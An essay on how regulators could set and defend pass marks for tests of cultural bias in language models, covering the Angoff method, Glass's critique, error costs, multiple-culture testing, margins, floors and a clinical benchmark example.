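The most widely used method comes from a 1971 handbook chapter by the American test specialist William Angoff, and the version that became popular was in a footnote. Each member of a panel pictures a "minimally acceptable person", someone who only just deserves to pass. For every question, the member estimates the chance that this person would answer correctly. The pass mark is the average of these estimates.

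Suppose a test on Nepali life has equal numbers of three kinds of question, and two panels each apply the method to language models instead of people.

| Kind of question | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Festivals | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Family etiquette | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Inheritance disputes | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Pass mark | 0.70 | 0.53 |

A model that scores 0.60 fails with the first panel and passes with the second. Both panels did their arithmetic correctly, but each had a different idea of a model that barely deserves to pass.

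Real panels disagree too. *Setting Passing Scores* (Cizek, 1996), a training module for examiners, gives the ratings of 13 judges on ten questions. The judges' averages ranged from 57% to 82% in the first round and from 63% to 79% in the second, and the pass mark came out at 73.8%. Three of the 13 would still have passed a candidate who scored 70%. Judges can usually see how their ratings compare with everyone else's in the second round, so some of the convergence may be conformity.

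A 1993 report for the National Academy of Education examined the method's use in a national assessment of American pupils and called it "fundamentally flawed", partly because judges may be unable to form a clear picture of a borderline pupil or keep it in mind from one question to the next. Cizek noted that hardly anyone had tested this claim, and expected examiners to go on using the method.

### Whether every mark is arbitrary

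The best-known attack on pass marks is *Standards and Criteria* (1976, published in a journal in 1978), by the American researcher Gene Glass. He reviewed six ways of setting a mark and concluded that each was "either blatantly arbitrary or derives from a set of arbitrary premises". Some experts started from 100% and subtracted an allowance for human error, which could be 5% or 20%. Others relied on the idea of minimal competence, which Glass thought had no basis in psychology. Whatever minimum typing speed somebody sets for secretaries, some who type more slowly will do the job well.

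Glass's strongest evidence was an experiment by Andrews and Hecht, in which eight judges set a pass mark for a 180-question professional exam in two ways. In one, they sorted the questions by difficulty and relevance and estimated a borderline candidate's success on each group. In the other, they crossed out the wrong answers such a candidate would recognise and assumed the candidate would guess among the rest. The first method gave a mark of 69% and the second 46%. Assuming scores followed a bell curve centred on 50%, Glass estimated that about 7% of candidates would pass under the first mark and 63% under the second.

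James Popham and other specialists replied that setting a mark takes judgment, but that judgment doesn't have to be capricious. A doctor can't derive the right dose of a painkiller from trial data alone, because relief has to be weighed against side effects, but the doctor can still give reasons that a colleague could check and dispute. *Standard Setting 101* (Kane and Kane, 2018), an article for American bar examiners, makes the same point about the cut-offs for body mass index. In 1998 a committee's new cut-offs reclassified nearly 30 million Americans as overweight. The committee used its judgment, but clinical research supported roughly where it drew the line.

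This reply works when the reasons rule out most of the possible marks. They did for body mass index, because no evidence would have supported a cutoff at half or double the usual figure. In the experiment by Andrews and Hecht, conscientious judges had reasons for both 46% and 69%, and more than half the candidates passed at the lower mark but failed at the higher one. So there can be good reasons for a mark even when most of the results depend on the method used to set it.

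Popham and the philosopher Michael Scriven also argued that using an imperfect mark can be better than having none. Glass disagreed and described a Florida school district that replaced "IQ below 75" with a new definition of mental retardation. The new definition sent so many pupils back to ordinary classes in September 1975 that administrators withdrew it after a chaotic month. In *Cut scores and democracy*, Dorn raises a political objection to defending marks by their good effects. The policy depends on deceiving the public if people accept a mark as a measure of competence while experts only want to use it to put pressure on schools.

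### What it takes to validate a mark

Kane (1994), in *Validating the Performance Standards Associated with Passing Scores*, split the problem into a performance standard, which is a description of what is good enough, and a passing score, which is the number meant to represent it. For the Nepali test, the description might be "people who follow the model's advice on family ceremonies seldom offend their relatives", and the number might be 0.70. The mark is valid only if two assumptions hold:

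- the number matches the description, so that models above 0.70 mostly give advice of that quality and models below it mostly don't;
- the description suits the decision, such as whether a travel company should offer the model to its customers.

The first assumption is a matter of evidence, and the second is a matter of policy. Kane and Kane suggest checking whether the procedure was reasonable and open, whether different judges and panels give similar results, and whether the mark agrees with outside evidence. A ministry that publishes its procedure has done only the first check.

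Tests of cultural values have trouble meeting the first assumption even before anyone chooses a pass mark. Nguyen and Ahmad found that for a large share of their model-question pairs, the answers were too noisy to support any claim about culture. Because framing changes scores, *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, relies on how models rank. A buyer can use the ranking to find the most individualist model, but not to establish that any model is acceptable, which a pass mark must do.

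### No agreed picture of a barely acceptable model

A bar examiner has met weak lawyers who still serve their clients, and can picture one while reading a question. A panel judging a chatbot for Pakistani families would first have to agree on its purpose. One panelist might want it to reflect local opinion, another to know local law, and a third to protect daughters' rights, and each would picture a different borderline model.

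The panel can average its estimates on questions of fact, because everyone agrees on the right answer and disagrees only about how hard the question is. Averaging fails on questions of value. If half the panel thinks a good model should always tell the daughter she may refuse the marriage, and the other half thinks it never should, the average is 0.5. A model that gives each answer half the time would match that average, but nobody on the panel would accept it.

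### From a score to a harm

Kane and Kane compare setting a pass mark to choosing the dose of a drug. Researchers plot the dose against the patient's response. The choice is easiest when nothing happens below a dose of about 30 and nearly the full effect appears just above it. If the response rises gently from 0 to 60, almost any dose in between can be justified, and Kane and Kane say that exams are usually more like this. Nobody has plotted the equivalent curve for cultural bias, which would show how harm to users changes with the test score.

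Existing evidence suggests that the curve for some tests may be nearly flat. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether 21 models know which cultures a norm applies to, and how they behave in simulated conversations. Models that were nearly perfect at classifying norms still gave harmful responses in over 40% of the conversations. A regulator who set a pass mark of 95% on the classification task would pass them. The rate of harmful responses is uncertain because all the prompts are in English and the benchmark relies partly on a model judge, but the gap is too wide to be only a judging error.

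*HALF* (2025), which weights unfairness by how severe the harm would be in use, found the same for demographic groups. On one mental-health dataset, a small Llama model was about as accurate as commercial models when the text mentioned no demographic details, but its results shifted by 14.6 points on average when the researchers added such details.

Nuclear safety limits are expressed in terms of the harm itself. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), British regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in 1,000,000 as broadly acceptable. People can dispute these figures, but everyone agrees that they measure the risk of death and that deaths are bad. A score of 0.70 on a map of values is harder to interpret because it isn't expressed in units of an agreed harm.

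### What each kind of mistake costs

A regulator can fail an acceptable model or pass an unacceptable one. Call the cost of the first mistake F and the cost of the second P. If q is the chance that a model with a given score is unacceptable, passing it costs less on average whenever

q < F / (F + P)

If wrongly passing a model is as bad as wrongly failing it, the regulator should pass any model that is more likely acceptable than not. For a chatbot that tells Hausa-speaking parents how much fever medicine to give, wrongly passing might be nine times as bad as wrongly failing, so the regulator should pass the model only if q, the probability that it is unacceptable, is below 10%. For one that suggests recipes, wrongly failing might be four times as bad as wrongly passing, and the limit rises to 80%. The regulator could therefore be right to fail a model for one use and pass it for the other,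 even with the same score.

Glass pointed out that formulas like this still rely on a judgment about how much harm each kind of error does, and different people will judge that differently. With culture, both errors often harm the same people. If a regulator withdraws a model because it serves Hausa speakers badly, those speakers may have to go back to an older model or use English. The harm from failing the model depends on how much worse those substitutes are, which can't be measured by testing the model alone.

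A stricter pass mark can also affect mainly one group. Kane and Kane describe two groups of candidates, with the mark near the middle of one group's scores and far below most of the other's. Moving it by ten points changes the result for many people in the first group and hardly anyone in the second. On Choi and colleagues' test of cultural sensitivities, a 50% pass mark meant to limit Western dominance would remove most of the models built for a particular country but keep Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

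### Training for the test

If a score decides whether a company may sell a model, the company will optimize for that score. Eren and Cook (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, used software to rewrite prompts to reduce a model's measured distance from a country's survey answers. This often worked better than writing prompts by hand. Their aim was to make models more useful to people in those countries, but a developer facing a legal limit on the same distance could easily use the same software to meet it, whether or not the model's advice improved.

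*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) warns of a related problem, that developers could tune a model to excel on the groups in a published test while it serves other groups less well. For example, a test that covers Nigeria through Yoruba and Hausa gives developers no reason to improve how a model handles Igbo.

Keeping the questions secret helps, but it makes mistakes in the answer key harder for outsiders to find. It also does nothing about groups the test leaves out. A regulator could draw the groups at random each year from a long public list, so developers don't know in advance which ones will count.

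### Fifty cultures at once

Suppose that a model must pass separately for each of 50 cultures, and that an acceptable model has a 5% chance of failing each test through bad luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that it fails at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92

An acceptable model would therefore fail at least one test 92% of the time. Results for neighbouring cultures are probably correlated, which would lower this figure, but even with only ten independent tests, the model would fail at least one 40% of the time.

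To bring the overall chance of a false fail back to 5%, the regulator has to cut the chance in each culture to about 0.1%. On a test with 100 questions per culture, a model whose true accuracy is 90% in every culture would miss a pass mark of 85 in any given culture about 4% of the time. The mark has to drop to 80 to bring that below 0.1%. But a model whose true accuracy is only 83% in one culture would then pass there more than 80% of the time, instead of about a third of the time. The regulator can reduce both errors at once only by adding questions, which local people have to write and check in every culture.

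### Floors, comparisons and margins

An invented example makes the alternatives to a single pass mark easier to compare. A company replaces an old model with a new one. Both models and some local people answer the same 200 factual questions about each country. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Country | Old model | New model | Local people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 88 | 93 | 95 |
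| Egypt | 74 | 82 | 80 |
| Nepal | 55 | 53 | 60 |

The new model averages 76, so it clears a single mark of 75, although its score for Nepal has fallen.

One alternative is to set a minimum score for every country. *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of digital work, combines a minimum with an overall threshold. A task passes if its overall score is at least 85% and no part of the work scores below 3 out of 5. A minimum of 50 would pass the new model in Nepal too. Whether 50 is too low depends on what the questions are about, because getting half the answers wrong could kill children if they are about medicine doses but would only be a nuisance if they are about festival dates.

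A floor is much easier to justify when it applies to one named harm, such as telling a parent to give a dangerous dose. Even people who disagree about arranged marriage agree that overdoses are harmful, so Kane's second assumption holds. The floor is still hard to test, because being 95% confident that a model gives a dangerous answer less than 1% of the time takes about 300 questions in a row without one, or 15,000 for 50 languages. Even a model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would give at least one dangerous answer in about a quarter of those languages, so the rule would need a second test before anyone withdrew the model.

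Glass proposed judging change instead of level. People who can't agree on what a good reading score is can usually agree that a rise is better than a fall. Under a rule of no decline, the new model fails for Nepal. But suppose it got 13 Nepali questions right that the old model had missed, and missed 17 that the old model had got right. A net loss of four questions could easily be chance. Glass conceded that judging change still requires a threshold, because somebody has to decide how large a decline is too large. The rule also lets a new model serve a country badly, as long as it does no worse than the old one.

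*Governance-as-Code* (2026) combines a floor with a limit on decline, as a way of turning the "appropriate" robustness that the EU's AI Act requires into a number:

required score = max(floor, baseline − δ)

The baseline is the level the provider claimed in its technical documents, and δ is the largest drop the provider has declared tolerable. With a floor of 50, a baseline of 55 and a δ of 5, the new model would pass for Nepal. A provider can lower its pass mark by claiming a lower baseline, but not below the floor. The paper acknowledges that the formula lets auditors see the judgment involved but does not remove it.

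A statistical margin accounts for chance more carefully. The regulator decides before the test that a decline of up to, say, 5 points is acceptable, and the company has to show that the true decline is smaller. In the example, the 90% confidence interval for the change in Nepal runs from −6.5 to +2.5 points. Because this interval extends below −5 and also includes zero, the test doesn't show that the model is good enough or that it is worse. With about 450 questions and the same results, the interval would fall inside the margin.

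*NOLLI* (2026) used a 10-point margin to compare how well models solve logic puzzles in Korean and English. Four models showed a detectable difference between the languages, but none exceeded 4.8 points, so the study counted their performance in the two languages as equivalent in practice. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) set a margin of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and also reported the smallest margin at which each pair of systems would count as equivalent. In the Nepali example, that smallest margin would be 6.5 points. A reader who cares a great deal about Nepal could reject the model because of that figure, whatever margin the regulator chose.

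Margins work well for facts and skills that should be the same everywhere, but poorly for values, where some people want a model's answers to differ between languages. Small losses can also add up if each release is compared only with the one before it. A model that loses 4 points every time would stay within a 5-point margin but be 20 points worse after five releases, so new releases should be compared with a fixed older model.

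### Local people as the yardstick

The local people in the example scored only 60 on the Nepali questions, which suggests that the questions were hard or badly chosen. Dividing the new model's score by the local people's score corrects for hard questions and gives 53/60, or 0.88, for Nepal and slightly more than 1 for Egypt.

The correction doesn't set the pass mark. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) asks whether a model should match the average person or the best one, and whether it has to do so for every subgroup. If the regulator demands 90% of the local score, the new model fails for Nepal by one point, or two questions out of 200. If the local score came from students in Kathmandu, it may not be a suitable standard for a farmer in the hills.

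On questions of opinion, the natural standard is how often two local people agree. But a model that always gives the majority's answer can exceed that rate without ever giving the minority's view, so a regulator who uses this standard also needs to compare the spread of the model's answers with that of local people's answers.

Borrowing a pass mark from another field doesn't help either. Researchers often call agreement between judges "substantial" when the statistic measuring it is above 0.61, following a scale from behavioural science. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that treating this scale as a standard for model judges is a category error, because the scale was developed for human raters. The paper proposes its own thresholds, which again depend on what the evaluation is for.

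### Marks set by the people affected, for one use

The American researcher Richard Jaeger proposed another method, in which each population with a legitimate interest in the result has its own panel. The examiners calculate each panel's median mark and adopt the lowest. This protects pupils in a school exam, but with a language model it would protect the developer. If mothers want a mark of 90, midwives 85 and hospital managers 70, Jaeger's rule gives 70, and the mothers bear the risk. Adopting the highest median would be safer for them, but any one panel could then block every model.

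Panels can also judge real conversations instead of imagining a borderline model. Suppose a hospital in Kano wants a chatbot for new mothers. Local mothers and midwives read conversations from 30 models and judge whether each model is good enough. The hospital plots the share of favourable verdicts against each model's test score and sets the mark where the share passes one half, or nine tenths if wrongly passing a model is much worse than wrongly failing one. Examiners call this the contrasting groups method, and it answers the criticism that nobody can picture a barely acceptable candidate. If the share doesn't rise with test scores, the hospital learns that the test is useless for this purpose.

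Such a mark would apply only to one hospital's chatbot. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) defends such a narrow scope. A rate of missed cases that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis, so the paper proposes that general standards describe methods and evidence, and that separate profiles set thresholds for each use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy". In their example, software that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups has to outperform dermatologists, while software that only assists a family doctor may not need to.

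Even a pass mark set for a single use can be too crude where rights are at stake. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) observes that a standard sorts systems into compliant and non-compliant, while protecting fundamental rights usually requires weighing the circumstances of each case. If a model advises 98 of 100 daughters well and tells the other two that they must obey their parents, its 98% score leaves out those two daughters' circumstances, such as whether they had anyone else to ask.

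### Profiles without a verdict

A regulator could also require companies to publish results for each country, use and kind of question, with error margins, and leave the decision to buyers. *Measurement Without Validity* describes evaluation cards, standard templates on which testers disclose how they ran an evaluation. Publishing separate results avoids most of the obstacles above, because nobody has to choose a borderline model, decide how much each mistake should count or set a rule for combining 50 cultures. A Nepali buyer could also see the results for Nepal, which can't be read from an average.

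The buyer still has to decide, and a school in Kathmandu may lack the time or staff to interpret 50 columns of results. Large buyers will set their own thresholds, possibly in private. A profile is more useful when it shows how the choice of pass mark would affect the results. *EverydayBench* recalculated its results at a series of task cut-offs from 75% to 95%, and the ranking of systems became noticeably less stable only at 95%. Testers of cultural bias could publish how many models pass at each of several marks. If the same models passed at 70, 75 and 80, the choice among those marks would hardly matter.

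### Where a number can be defended

A pass mark is easiest to justify when the task is narrow, people agree about the harm, and the test has a known standard or reference population. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) comes close to meeting these conditions. Daniel Epstein, a doctor in Melbourne, wrote 142 questions about Australian medical rules, such as who qualifies for a funded vaccine, and put them to 28 models. Official documents answer all but five of the questions, which the guidelines leave open. Some rules differ for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, so a model that applies the general rule can lead to them being denied care. It is clear who a wrong answer would harm, although the test covers only a small part of culture.

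Epstein first set the pass mark at 90%, then raised it to 95% after seeing results, on the grounds that an error rate of one in ten is too high for rules that decide a subsidy or a vaccine. The paper discloses this change and describes the 95% mark as the author's judgment, not a standard. A model passes if its whole confidence interval lies above the mark and fails if the whole interval lies below it. Otherwise the result is undecided, and the remedy is to write more questions.

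The best model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, answered 127 of 137 scored questions correctly. That is 92.7%, with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%, so the result was undecided under either mark. About 350 questions would settle it if the model kept scoring the same. The verdict also depends on whether the answer keys are correct. One key came from an outdated review, and 19 of the 28 models were marked wrong for giving the current rule. If the keys for two of GPT-6 Astra Pro's 127 correct answers also turned out to be wrong, it would fail.

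A model can still score well overall while doing poorly on questions about one group. Twenty of the questions concern Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health, and a model could miss six of them and still pass if the mark were 95% with no interval. All 28 models got one of the twenty wrong, a question about a recently changed vaccine recommendation, and 25 of them gave the earlier rule. When given the official text, all 28 answered correctly. A pass mark applied to the model alone could therefore fail a product that reliably looks up the rule, so a buyer needs to test the deployed version.

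Epstein's test shows that a defensible pass mark still involves judgment and may not produce a verdict. But critics can dispute the reasons for the mark, correct the answer keys and work out how many questions a verdict would need. They couldn't do the same for a rule that a model must score 75 on "cultural bias" in every country and for every use. They wouldn't know how a model that scored 74 would affect people, and adding questions would only measure the wrong thing more precisely. The same goes for marks that penalise a model for disagreeing with a country's majority, unless the model is meant to predict what that majority thinks.

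### What defenders of a single mark can say

Defenders can answer that this holds cultural tests to a higher standard than other tests people accept. Glass saw little reason to think that roads would be less safe if the written driving test allowed two or three times as many errors, yet few people conclude that the test should be abolished. Like a speed limit, the income limit for American food aid, $1,307 a month in 2018, separates people whose situations are nearly identical. But Kane and Kane point out that a programme for millions of people can't run without a cutoff. Officials who had to weigh every family's circumstances would be slower and probably less fair.

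Defenders could add that a dozen separate marks for hospitals, schools and courts will favour companies that can afford a dozen tests.

These are good reasons for having a rule, but they don't show that the rule should use a score for cultural bias. Income is a fair measure of whether a family can buy food, but nobody has shown that a position on a map of values is a fair measure of whether a model harms its users. Until somebody does, defenders of a pass mark have a better case for one that triggers questions than for one that bans a model, much as the four-fifths rule made employers justify their hiring tests. False alarms would then do far less harm. With 50 cultures and a 5% chance of a false fail in each, an acceptable model would fail in two or three on average. The developer would have to let local people regrade the answers for those cultures, and the regulator would act only if the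 new grades confirmed the failure.
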